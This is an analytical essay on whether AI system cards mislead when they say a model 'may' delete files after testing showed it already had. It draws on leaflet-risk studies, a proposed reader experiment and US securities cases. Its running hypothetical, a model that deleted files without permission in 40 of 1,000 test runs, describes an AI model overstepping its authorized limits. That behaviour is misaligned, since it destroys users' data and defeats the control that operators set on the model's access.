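The best evidence that people overestimate risks described in words comes from research on drug leaflets. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten randomized trials in which some participants read that a side effect was "common" or "rare" and others read a figure. European guidance at the time defined "common" as affecting at least 1 in 100 people but fewer than 1 in 10. People who read "common" gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the figure, and for "rare" the gap was about 10 points. People who read figures also said they were more likely to take the drug. In an experiment with 120 patients on statins, described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), the average estimate was 34.2% for "common" and 8.1% for the equivalent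 figure.

Numbers did not fully solve the problem. Depending on the trial, only 9% to 50% of the people who read a figure gave the correct probability afterward. Two British research groups ran all the trials, and all but one of the trials used imaginary situations.

Much of the overestimation comes from the official definitions. In ordinary English, a side effect that affects 4% of patients is not common, so someone who guesses 34% has understood the word but doesn't know its official definition. This problem doesn't apply directly to "may", which has no official range and which none of these trials tested.

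People who estimate that a risk is high don't necessarily expect it to affect them. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side‐effect expectations?*, a survey of adults in England, found that the probabilities people assigned to words such as "common" had little if any effect on whether they expected side effects themselves. A hospital manager could likewise read "may delete files" as a substantial risk and still not expect to lose any of her own.

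### Overestimating a risk that seems not to have happened

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared hedged wording with different alternatives. In the drug-leaflet trials, words made the risk seem larger than small numbers did. In the alcohol experiment, "may" made the risk seem smaller than a flat assertion did. Premise 1 depends on how "may" compares with a report that the harm has happened, and it concerns whether readers believe anyone has observed the harm rather than how large they think the risk is. A manager who reads that the model may delete files could guess that it will do so in 15% of tasks, almost four times the rate in the test, and still believe that nobody has ever seen it happen.

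If "may" leads people to overestimate the risk, it might only make the hospital more careful, but it could lead the software company to turn down a model that would have been useful. A guess is also easier to abandon than an estimate based on a count, even if the two are the same at first.

Suppose two managers both expect a model to delete something in 4% of tasks. One has read that it did so in 40 of 1,000 tasks. The other has read only that it "may" do so, and she gives her guess as much weight as she would give to seeing one deletion in 25 tasks. Each then tries the model on 50 tasks and sees no deletions, which would happen about one time in eight if the true rate were 4%. The manager who guessed now has the equivalent of one deletion in 75 tasks, so her estimate falls to 1.3%. The manager who read the count has 40 in 1,050, so her estimate falls only to 3.8%. The manager who guessed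 might now give the model full access to the archive.

The experiments make premise 1 plausible. People readily infer from "may" that a speaker would not make the stronger claim, and "may" usually makes the writer seem less sure than a flat statement would. But the researchers did not ask participants whether the harm had already happened, and the results on tact and on "can" suggest that some readers will assume it has. The share of system card readers who would assume this is unknown.

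### An experiment for system cards

Research on AI documentation has rarely examined how readers interpret it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes many studies of what the documents contain or leave out, and others that make recommendations based on interviews, surveys and experience. A few studies have involved users. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 paper by Crisan and colleagues, who found that interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), participants used short cards on the risks and benefits of systems such as license plate detectors. Some found the cards too simple, and one compliance expert complained that they did not fully explain some of the material. These studies did not compare a hedged warning with a plain one.

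Such a comparison would not be hard to run. The participants should be people who choose software for hospitals, companies and public agencies, since they have seen many routine warnings and have learned which ones to ignore. Each would read a two-page summary from an invented system card and then decide whether to use the model. The researchers would assign participants at random to versions that differ only in what they say about deletions:

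- "The model may delete files without permission."
- "In testing, the model deleted files without permission in 40 of 1,000 runs."
- Both sentences, with the warning first.

Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. The count differs from the warning in two ways, because it reports that deletions happened and also gives a number. A fourth group would therefore read that the model "sometimes deleted files without permission in testing", which reports the deletions without a number. A fifth group would read nothing about deletions. Its members might also assume that there were none, so the researchers could blame "may" only to the extent that this false belief was more common among people who read the warning.

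The decision should come first, because questions about deletions would alert participants to the issue. Participants would choose between giving the model full access to an archive, letting it read and sort files but not delete them, asking the developer for more information, and waiting for another model. They would then answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" when asked whether the developer had seen the model delete files in testing. Similar questions about other behaviors would help hide the study's purpose. Finally, participants would estimate the number of deletions in the next 1,000 tasks and rate how sure the developer seemed that the model deletes files.

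Premise 1 would have strong support if most people who read only the warning answered "no" and the group with no warning answered "no" less often. If most of the warning's readers answered "can't tell", that would mean they had stopped at step 4. If most answered "yes", premise 1 would fail, at least for these readers, and the result would favor the developer's defense that everyone understands "may" to mean "sometimes".

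People who read both sentences should answer "yes" about as often as people who read only the count, because the count cancels the implicature. They might still estimate a higher risk. The University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) reports a trial in which people who read a figure along with a word such as "common" or "rare" thought side effects were more likely than people who read only the figure. "May" could have a similar effect. If it does, a developer that prints both sentences would be honest about what happened but would make the risk seem larger than the count alone would.

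The decisions would also provide evidence on premise 3, that the difference is material. If people who read "sometimes deleted" gave the model full access less often than people who read "may", the report of the event would have affected their decisions even without a number. The researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or 850 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%, and somewhat more if they corrected for multiple comparisons.

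A follow-up could test the harder case in which the summary uses "may" and the count of observed cases appears 200 pages later. Participants would receive the whole card and have half an hour to decide, and the researchers could record how many opened the page with the count.

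## The securities rule against calling a past event a possibility

Shareholders have repeatedly sued companies for warning that something "could" go wrong when it already had. In these cases, US judges ask what a reasonable investor would understand from the warning. In four cases since 2021, appeals courts have concluded that such an investor could take it to mean that the problem had not happened yet. Judges don't survey investors to decide this, and nobody has measured how many readers take "may" to mean "not observed so far".

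### Lies, half-truths and silence

The suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. The rule implements section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits deception in buying and selling securities such as shares. One part of the rule prohibits making untrue statements of material fact, or leaving out a material fact if the remaining statements are misleading without it. "Material" means much the same here as in premise 3, with a reasonable investor as the reader.

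The Department of Justice can prosecute violations, the SEC can bring civil cases, and investors can sue for their losses. An investor must show that the company made a materially misleading statement or omission, and that it did so with scienter, which means an intent to mislead or serious recklessness about misleading. The investor must also connect the deception to the purchase or sale of a security, and show that they relied on the deception and lost money because of it. Disputes over the word "may" mostly concern the first two requirements.

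Rule 10b-5 does not oblige companies to tell investors everything they would like to know, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows most clearly. Macquarie owned terminals that stored liquids, and according to the investor who sued, the largest product in them was a heavy fuel oil. This oil typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its shares fell about 41%. The investor argued that another SEC regulation required companies to disclose known trends of this kind, and that Macquarie had violated Rule 10b-5 simply by not doing so.

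Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this argument. A company makes a pure omission when it says nothing on a subject and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. Pure omissions don't violate this part of Rule 10b-5, even when another regulation required the company to speak, although the SEC can still enforce that other regulation. This part of the rule does prohibit half-truths, which are literally true statements that mislead because they leave out a fact needed to understand them. In her example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth. She also gave the example of a land seller who tells a half-truth by telling the buyer about two roads that may be built nearby, but not about a third that might cut the property in two.

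Under this distinction, a developer that printed nothing about file deletions would resemble the silent child, while a developer that printed "may take actions the user did not authorize" has made a statement, so one can ask what it leaves out. In a footnote, Sotomayor declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, because the case did not require it. For warnings about risk, most of the answers have come from the appeals courts.

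### What a risk factor is

Companies with publicly traded shares file an annual report, Form 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports, Form 10-Q, with the SEC. In the annual report's "Risk Factors" section, the company discusses the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The SEC wants each risk explained in plain English under a heading that describes it, and discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in the Facebook case in October 2024, traces the section to SEC guidance from 1964 on speculative securities. The SEC made the guidance a requirement in 1982 and extended it to annual reports in 2005.

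A typical risk factor warns of a triggering event and its consequence, usually harm to the business, as in "a data breach could damage our reputation". Warnings in system cards can have the same form, such as "the model may delete files, which could interrupt customers' work". Much of the securities litigation is about whether a warning misleads when the triggering event has happened but the consequence has not.

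Courts objected to hypothetical wording long before the recent cases. The Department of Justice cites a 1996 opinion by Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice. Shareholders alleged that Westinghouse had told investors that whether its loss reserves were adequate depended on the economy, when it knew the reserves were already too small for current economic conditions. Alito wrote that a reasonable investor would be very interested in knowing this. In 2009, the drug company Matrixx lost a similar argument in another appeals court. It had warned that lawsuits over its products could hurt its brand, without mentioning that someone had already sued. The court found the warning misleading because it discussed such lawsuits only in the abstract.

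### What a court decides before trial

In each of the four recent cases, the company asked a judge to dismiss the suit before trial. At that stage, the court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would be a violation. An appeals court that revives a suit has decided only that the shareholders could win if they proved what they allege, not that the company committed fraud. Many of the facts in these cases are still allegations.

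Surviving a motion to dismiss is harder in these cases than in most lawsuits. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders must identify each misleading statement and explain why it misleads. They must also state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, which must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

### Alphabet: a bug that the company had fixed

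Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its annual report for 2017 that concerns about its handling of personal information "could damage our reputation" and hurt its results. In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, the company referred back to this warning and reported no material changes to its risk factors.

According to the complaint, Google had by then discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that since 2015 had allowed outside developers to collect data users had marked as private, including email addresses, birth dates and relationship status. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs. It could estimate that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not estimate how many developers had misused the data. Around April 2018, its legal and policy staff wrote a memo on the bug and other weaknesses they considered serious. They warned that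 disclosure would immediately attract regulators and almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress.

The complaint alleges that Pichai read the memo in early April, and that he and Alphabet's chief executive, Larry Page, decided not to disclose the problem. Alphabet filed the first of the two quarterly reports on April 23. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell about $76 over three days.

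The district court dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the part about the quarterly reports. Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that warning of risks that "could" or "may" occur is misleading to a reasonable investor when the company knows they have already happened.

Alphabet's main defense was that it had fixed the bug before filing either report. Ikuta gave several reasons why this did not help. Google's business depended on trust, so fixing the bug did not remove the consequences of three years of exposure. The bug had also gone unnoticed all that time, which suggested poor security controls, and the memo described other vulnerabilities. These reasons might not apply to a company whose fix fully resolved the problem. A developer that has trained a behavior out of its model before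 release would want to show that its fix did so.

Ikuta also mentioned a similar case, in which the court rejected a claim that Tesla had misled investors about its past or current difficulties. Tesla had told investors about challenges it would have to overcome to meet a goal, and had acknowledged that it had already experienced such challenges. Its wording resembles "the model may delete files, and in testing it did", where the second half keeps readers from inferring that the behavior hasn't happened yet.

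### Facebook: other people's misuse of data

Facebook's annual report for 2016, filed in February 2017, warned that failing to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm the business. It also warned that if outside developers did not follow adequate security practices, someone might improperly access or use the data.

This had already happened. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had offered a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people took it, and through them he obtained data on tens of millions of their friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. When *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015, Facebook said it was carefully investigating. Soon afterward, a Facebook executive told Cambridge Analytica that the firm had received the data in violation of Facebook's terms and must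 delete it. Facebook did not publish this conclusion or notify the affected users. In March 2018, further reporting revealed the scale of the misuse, and Facebook's shares fell nearly 18% within a week.

The SEC sued in 2019, alleging that the hypothetical phrasing falsely implied that no developer had seriously misused Facebook's data. Facebook settled for $100 million, so no court ruled on the allegation. In the shareholders' suit, the district court dismissed three successive complaints, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the scandal was already harming Facebook's business when the company issued the warnings.

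A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The majority held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the warnings about misuse of data were false, because Facebook knew such misuse had already occurred. In the majority's view, the breach itself made the warnings misleading, even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. But the panel upheld the dismissal of claims over warnings about security breaches, and over a warning that the public might not find Facebook's products trustworthy. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on the remaining warnings. He would have required the shareholders to allege that Facebook knew the breaches would immediately harm its business or reputation.

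Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court and argued mainly that a risk warning implies nothing about the past, which is the objection to premise 1. Its fallback was a rule that a warning misleads only when the company is virtually certain that the undisclosed event will harm its business.

The Department of Justice and the SEC supported the shareholders. They argued that a warning about a possible event is materially misleading if a reasonable investor would take it to mean that the event had not occurred and would also consider the event significant in judging the company's prospects. They gave the example of a realtor who tells a buyer that a rise in crime could reduce the value of a house, when a wave of burglaries has just hit the neighborhood. This misleads the buyer even if prices have not yet moved. Someone who says that rain would cancel next month's outdoor concert does not mislead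 anyone by failing to mention that it rained yesterday, because nobody would take the statement to mean that it had been dry, and yesterday's rain makes no difference to the concert.

This is nearly the implicature argument in legal terms, and the government had a precedent for it. In 2015 the Supreme Court had held that a statement of opinion can imply facts about how the speaker formed the opinion. The government argued that a statement about the future can likewise imply facts about the past. Facebook pointed out that the same report had disclosed past hacking and other cyberattacks. But Cambridge Analytica had not hacked anything, and the government replied that the disclosure made matters worse, because an investor who sees a company report past incidents of one kind has more reason to think there were none of another kind.

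The Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it in late 2024 without a ruling. It said it had "improvidently granted" review, meaning that it should not have taken the case. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it binds only the courts in that circuit.

The suit went back to the district court, where Facebook again asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss it. His order of February 27, 2026, in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (N.D. Cal.) let the claims about the risk factors continue only on the theory that Facebook knew of the original transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica. The shareholders had two other theories about these warnings, that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica had kept using the data after promising to delete it and that Facebook itself gave certain favored companies access. Davila rejected both because the shareholders had not pursued them in their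 appeal.

Davila's order also addressed scienter, which the appeals court had left open for these warnings. Facebook argued that it made no sense for a company to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long, lawyer-drafted filing. Davila replied that these filings exist to inform the market, so false statements in them misinform it. Facebook also argued that the press had already reported the misuse. Davila found that most of the articles mentioned it only in passing, and that news outlets, not Facebook, had disclosed it. He distinguished a 2025 case in which the company itself had disclosed the disputed information in many other places, which made an intent to deceive unlikely. A developer that writes "may" in its summary and prints the count 200 pages later would have a stronger argument than Facebook did that it didn't intend to deceive, although its readers could be just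 as mistaken.

### Peloton: too many exercise bikes

The exercise equipment company Peloton warned in filings of May, August and November 2021 that it might have excess inventory if it failed to forecast demand accurately. Shareholders alleged that it already had too much. Judge Andrew Carter dismissed their suit in New York, and they appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state.

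In *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Peloton Interactive, Inc.* (2025), the Second Circuit revived the claims based on these warnings. The principle was not new, as the National Law Review noted. The decision matters mainly because it came from a different court, which shows that the reasoning in *Alphabet* and *Facebook* is not confined to the Ninth Circuit. It also applied the principle to an ordinary business problem, excess inventory. Unlike a data breach, a surplus develops gradually, and a company can dispute when it became excessive.

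Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the court upheld the dismissal of claims over six other statements. Judge Jon Newman dissented, arguing that the remaining statements were not misleading given the other information available to investors. He also expected the suit to fail in the end because the shareholders would be unable to prove intent to defraud.

On September 4, 2026, Peloton's lawyers, Jenner & Block (2026), announced that they had won dismissal of all remaining claims, again before trial. The shareholders had until September 28 to ask permission to file a new complaint. The dismissal does not undo the appeals court's reading of the warnings, because a district judge cannot overrule an appeals court. But it shows that a company may lose little when an appeals court finds that its warning could have misled investors.

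### Funko: unsold figurines in the Arizona sun

The most detailed ruling concerns Funko, a company that makes vinyl figurines of film and television characters. Much of its range sells only while a film or series is popular, and Funko can't sell a figurine once its license for the character ends. Unsellable figurines become "dead inventory", which costs money to store. In 2019 Funko accumulated 10 to 12 million of them. It wrote off $16.8 million of stock, and its shares fell 40% in one day.

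In filings from March, May, August and November 2022, Funko warned that if sales fell short of its forecasts, "we could have excess inventory" that it might have to store for a long time, sell cheaply or discard. It gave the 2019 write-down as an example. The August and November filings also mentioned that customers had recently canceled some orders.

The complaint describes conditions during this time at Funko's new warehouse in Buckeye, Arizona, which opened in April 2022 with only 12 of its 84 planned loading bays working. The software to run it wasn't ready, so workers tracked stock with spreadsheets and handwritten notes. By the end of May the racks were full and boxes were piling up on the floor. One supervisor estimated that 30% of what arrived was dead inventory, which managers had decided to move there instead of destroying. Staff were soon searching for missing products 120 times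 a day. Over the summer Funko parked 300 to 500 rented shipping containers of figurines outside, and by August its orders were 50 days late.

On November 3, Funko told investors that its costs were higher than expected and that it had 88.7% more inventory than a year earlier. Its shares fell 59% the next day. In March 2023 it announced that it would write down a further $30 to $36 million of inventory.

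The district court dismissed *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc.* (2026), but in February 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel revived the claims about the inventory warnings. On September 2 the panel amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case. Judge Salvador Mendoza stated the principle more directly than the earlier opinions had, writing that a warning about a future risk "implicitly serves as a comment on the present state of affairs". Investors can infer from it that the problem has not arisen yet. In the amendment, the panel added that the shareholders had alleged falsity even more clearly than those in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, because the harm at Funko had already begun and was continuing. In the earlier cases, the company could at least argue that only the triggering event had happened.

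Mentioning the 2019 write-down did not protect Funko. Mendoza thought it gave investors the impression that 2022 was unlike 2019. A past example shows readers that the company reports such events, so they will expect it to report a current one too. A system card could mislead in the same way if it said that the model may delete files, "as an earlier model did in testing", when the new model had also done so.

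The panel compared each warning closely with the facts, and it reached different results on two other warnings, both about Funko's software. Funko had warned that failing to operate its existing software effectively could disrupt its business. The complaint alleged that this was already happening, so the claim survived. Funko had also warned that delays in installing new software could cause disruption. When it first gave that warning, in May, it had not yet missed its date for the new system. When it repeated the warning in August, it disclosed that it had postponed the remaining work until 2023 and warned only of "further delays". Those further delays had not occurred, so the panel upheld the dismissal of that claim.

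The reasoning is weakest for the earliest inventory warning. Funko issued it on March 3, a month before the warehouse opened, and the problems Mendoza listed as contradicting the warnings began in April. He did not consider the March filing separately. Funko may already have had a surplus in March, because it had allegedly destroyed no dead inventory for two years. But a court that later examines the evidence could reach different conclusions for different dates.

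Mendoza also held that shareholders can show a warning was misleading without showing that executives knew the facts. What the executives knew is relevant to scienter, and he concluded that a jury could find it absurd to suppose that the chief executive and chief financial officer were unaware of the problems. Managing inventory was central to Funko's business, and they had learned from the 2019 episode what a surplus could do. The chief operating officer was also spending a week or two of every month at the warehouse, and the three met regularly about the new software. But Mendoza noted that the shareholders had proved nothing yet. Whether conditions at Funko differed materially from the impression its warnings gave is still a question of fact.

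### Why the safe harbor did not protect Funko

The 1995 law also gives companies a "safe harbor", a protection from liability for forward-looking statements such as plans and predictions. In general, a shareholder who sues over a prediction has to show that whoever made it actually knew it was false. Showing that the prediction turned out to be wrong, or that it was reckless, isn't enough. Congress wanted companies to be able to discuss the future without being sued each time they misjudged it.

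Funko argued that its warnings were protected because "we could have excess inventory" is about the future, and the district court agreed. Mendoza accepted that the warnings discussed the future but found that the shareholders were objecting to the implication that Funko did not already have a surplus. That implication was about the present, so its truth depended on Funko's inventory on the day it filed the report.

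One remark by Funko's chief financial officer did fall within the safe harbor. In September 2022 she told investors that the company would probably need more distribution capacity at some point in its five-year plan, but not within the next year or so. About two weeks later, Funko had to hire another company to store its surplus. Her prediction was wrong, but the shareholders had not alleged enough to show that she knew that when she made it. The inventory warnings, by contrast, were allegedly already wrong when Funko issued them.

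A developer could make both kinds of statement about the same model. "We expect fewer than 1% of customers to see an unauthorized deletion" is a prediction that may turn out to be wrong. "The model may delete files" is also about the future, but if it suggests to readers that the model hasn't deleted any yet, that suggestion is already false, as the 40 logs show.

### A test for any document

The rulings and the government's brief suggest a test that does not depend on the document being a securities filing.

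1. Find the statement. If the document does not mention the subject, there is nothing to test.
2. Identify the event that the statement presents as possible, and separate it from the consequences. In "a breach could harm our reputation", the event is the breach.
3. Establish whether that event had already happened when the author issued the statement. An event of a different kind does not count, nor does a delay that the author had disclosed before warning of further ones.
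4. Ask whether a reasonable reader would take the statement, in its context, to mean that the event had not happened. A clear report of the event alongside the warning prevents this, but a report of some older or different event may make it more likely.
5. Ask whether the event is material to that reader.
6. Ask who knew about the event, and when. The answer affects whether the author is to blame, but a statement can mislead readers even if its author knew nothing.

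In the file-deletion case, the event is the model's unauthorized action in 40 test runs, which the card did not report. The hospital would have restricted what the model could do if it had known the count, so the count was material to at least that reader. The developer had the logs, although whoever drafted the summary might not have seen them.

The fourth step is less certain. Judges decide what a reasonable investor would infer by applying a legal standard to wording they have read closely, without data on how many investors actually drew the inference. Their agreement makes the inference more plausible, but the dissents by Bumatay and Newman show that experienced readers can disagree about the same warning. Investors also know that the law punishes half-truths in these filings, so they have a reason to trust the wording. Readers of a system card have the same reason only if such a law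 applies to the card.

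## Limits of the securities rule and the objections to it

On May 28, 2026, the Second Circuit refused to hold that a company misleads investors whenever it warns that something may happen when it already has, though the rulings on Alphabet, Facebook, Peloton and Funko might seem to imply this. The case was about plus-size clothing, and the same court had revived the Peloton suit the year before. The decision bears on premise 3, that the difference between "may happen" and "has happened" is material, because for some warnings the difference hardly matters.

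### Gap's plus-size clothes

The clothing company Gap owns Old Navy, a chain of more than 1,200 stores. In August 2021 Gap launched BODEQUALITY, a program that required Old Navy stores to carry every women's item in every size. To make room, the stores cut back on the sizes they already sold. According to the court's opinion (*Smith v. The Gap, Inc*, on FindLaw), some stores ran out of medium sizes within weeks and began marking down the larger ones. In December Gap's chief executive, Sonia Syngal, visited two stores in Sacramento, where the managers allegedly told her about the size mismatch. Gap withdrew the extra sizes from about 75 stores in January 2022, and by February or March it had decided to sell them only online. In late May it told investors that "execution missteps" with the program had hurt its results.

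The shareholders who sued Gap objected to warnings it had first printed in March 2021, before the program existed. One was that if Gap misjudged the market for its clothes, the markdowns needed to clear the excess stock would hurt its results. Gap referred investors back to these warnings in November 2021 and repeated them in its annual report of March 2022. The shareholders argued that by then Gap had misjudged the market and was marking clothes down. They wanted a rule that a company is liable whenever it warns of a risk without disclosing that the risk has already materialized in some way.

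The court rejected this rule and upheld the dismissal of the suit. It agreed that a warning can mislead by suggesting that a risk has not materialized, but held that this depends on context. Clothing retailers routinely misjudge demand and mark down the leftovers, so no reasonable investor would conclude from Gap's warning that it wasn't doing so. Gap had also used identical wording before and after the launch and never mentioned the program, so the warning appeared to be about the clothing business in general. Gap had also admitted that it had "not always predicted" its customers' preferences accurately.

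Gap's admission that it doesn't always predict what customers want resembles Funko's mention of its 2019 write-down, which did not help Funko. But Gap's admission was general and undated, and a retailer with that problem is probably getting something wrong now. Funko gave a single example from three years earlier, which suggested that its trouble was over.

The suit against Gap also failed on scienter. Syngal might have learned from two managers' complaints that some stores had a problem, but not that the program was failing nationwide. Gap first responded by withdrawing the sizes from about 6% of its Old Navy stores, which suggested that executives thought the problem was local. A developer that had noticed one odd deletion in one log could make a similar argument, but the argument would be much harder to make if the developer had counted such deletions across 1,000 runs.

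### Common risks and discrete events

The court distinguished "ubiquitous risks in the industry" from risks that are more discrete, depend on context or arise from a particular event. The distinction makes sense given what readers already believe. Suppose an investor is 95% sure that a large clothing retailer is currently marking down merchandise it misjudged. If the retailer confirms this, her estimate rises only to 100%. But if she thinks there is a 5% chance that a social network has let an outsider take data on tens of millions of people, confirmation raises her estimate twentyfold.

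Warnings about the same subject can be of different kinds, since Peloton and Funko had also warned about excess inventory. The court explained that Peloton had failed to sell over 91% of its inventory, which made large discounts inevitable, and had falsely described its discounts as a way to gain market share. Every retailer has some unsold stock, but very few have that much. A risk that is common at one scale can therefore be a discrete event at another, and a warning that doesn't mention scale lets readers assume the amount is ordinary.

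By that standard, the court may have been too lenient about Gap's last warning. When Gap repeated it on March 15, 2022, it had probably already decided to remove the extra sizes from all its stores, which goes beyond a routine markdown. The court did not consider that date separately. Its reasoning also favors boilerplate, because the vaguer a warning is and the longer a company has used it, the less it suggests about the present.

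The failure of the program could still have been important to investors. But the rule covers an omitted fact only if it is material and would correct an impression that the company's own words created. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore separate requirements, and a warning can meet premise 3 without meeting premise 1.

### Whether a warning can imply anything about the past

Facebook argued for a much broader limit in its *Brief for the Petitioners*, filed with the Supreme Court. It said that an ordinary risk factor implies nothing about past events, because a risk is a possible future loss. It also said that investors who want to know about the past will look to the disclosures that other SEC rules require on matters such as pending lawsuits and known trends. Facebook had also told readers of its annual report that "may" and similar expressions identified forward-looking statements.

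None of this rules out the inference that the event hasn't happened. An investor who looks through the rest of the report and finds no mention of the event has more reason to think it didn't happen. Even with a notice that "may" refers to the future, she doesn't know whether the same thing has happened before. Facebook itself accepted that a risk factor can mislead if it depends on an unstated fact that is false. The remaining dispute was over which facts a warning depends on, and these vary from one warning to another.

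Judge Bumatay's partial dissent, as Facebook summarizes it, stays closer to the wording of the warnings and reads them as being about harm to Facebook's reputation and business. He thought the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Facebook knew of any such harm when it filed the report. Facebook had also disclosed earlier attempts to take its data, and much of the Cambridge Analytica story was already public. In his view, an investor who still believed that Facebook had suffered no significant breach "wasn't acting so reasonably".

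His reading fits the risk factor's heading, which warned that improper access to data "could harm our reputation". It doesn't fit the sentence about outside developers with poor security, which warned that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". That sentence presented the misuse itself as a possibility, when it had already happened.

Facebook had a strong point on materiality, though. Its share price did not react in December 2015, when *The Guardian* first reported that Cambridge Analytica had the data. The price fell in 2018, after the press revealed that the firm had kept and continued to use the data, conduct that the shareholders' remaining claim didn't cover. This is some evidence that the original transfer alone mattered less to investors than the later deception, although they might have reacted differently to a confirmation from Facebook itself in 2017.

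Facebook also cited *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*, a 2015 decision of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Shareholders of Yum, which owned KFC, alleged that the company had warned of possible food safety problems when it already knew that chicken from some of its Chinese suppliers had failed tests for drug residues. The court reasoned that risk warnings concern the future, so investors are unlikely to infer anything from them about a company's current operations. The Department of Justice called the decision an outlier among the appeals courts, and because it is unpublished, it does not bind later Sixth Circuit panels. The outcome might be defensible on the narrower reasoning in *Gap*, if some food safety lapses are routine for a chain with thousands of restaurants. But the Sixth Circuit's general reasoning would also excuse the car rental agent who warns about punctures when he knows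 the tire is flat.

### The objection that liability makes disclosures longer

The business groups that supported Facebook in the Supreme Court worried mainly about the effect on annual reports, a concern Facebook shared. Facebook argued that, to avoid lawsuits, companies would list every past occurrence of every event they warn about, and investors would be "swamped with extraneous information". The worry about length is old. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), SEC Chair Paul Atkins quotes a 1976 opinion in which Justice Thurgood Marshall cautioned against burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

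*Gap* shows that courts don't demand such lists, since Gap won without cataloging its failed clothing lines. A company has to add a past event only if the event is material and the warning would otherwise suggest that it hadn't happened. A company can also delete the warning, since pure omissions don't violate this part of Rule 10b-5. But the SEC requires companies to discuss material risks, and cautionary statements help protect their predictions under the safe harbor, so deletion isn't always possible or wise. The rule therefore has the drawback of making some disclosures longer.

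Risk sections have grown for other reasons too. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech from February 2026, Atkins recalls that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what kept managers up at night. The section is now one of the longest in a typical report. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary when the section exceeds 15 pages, and many companies simply added one to the long version. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies have told the SEC they write at such length because it curbs opportunistic lawsuits. If a court denies protection to a warning about something that has already happened, general warnings become less valuable to companies, but cautious lawyers may also respond by adding more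 sentences. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Facebook's other practical objection was that shareholders would sue with hindsight. After a share price falls, their lawyers can search the company's old warnings for one that had already come true, and they will usually find one. If a company warns of 50 events, and each has an independent 5% chance of having happened in some form, the chance that at least one has happened is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. This is a good reason to reject the rule that Gap's shareholders proposed, but a weaker objection to a rule that disregards routine events and requires proof of scienter. It also has little force when the author knows about the event while writing the warning, as a developer with finished test results does.

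### Reform at the SEC

SEC Chair Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, the agency's main disclosure rules, in January 2026. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked for comments by April 13 on how to get companies to disclose material information without forcing them to disclose immaterial information.

In the February speech, Atkins suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. First, the SEC or the company would separately publish a list of risks that apply to most companies, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and annual reports could refer to it. Second, a new safe harbor would protect companies from liability for a material omission, under some or all of the anti-fraud rules, if they failed to disclose the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies."

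Both ideas separate general risks from a company's own, roughly as the court did in *Gap*. As Atkins worded it, the safe harbor would not have helped Facebook or Funko, because neither the transfer to Cambridge Analytica nor the overflowing warehouse in Arizona was an event likely to affect most companies. But Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) points out that Atkins left its boundaries open. The law firm expects a rule limiting liability for particular omissions to reshape SEC enforcement and private lawsuits. According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, a shared list would probably not shorten anything, because companies rely on detailed warnings to defend themselves in court.

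By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters. A few recommended a "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it isn't material. Atkins thought this might help, but told companies they were responsible for the length and clarity of their filings. An overlay would change what companies have to discuss, but would not by itself change how courts interpret the warnings that companies still choose to print.

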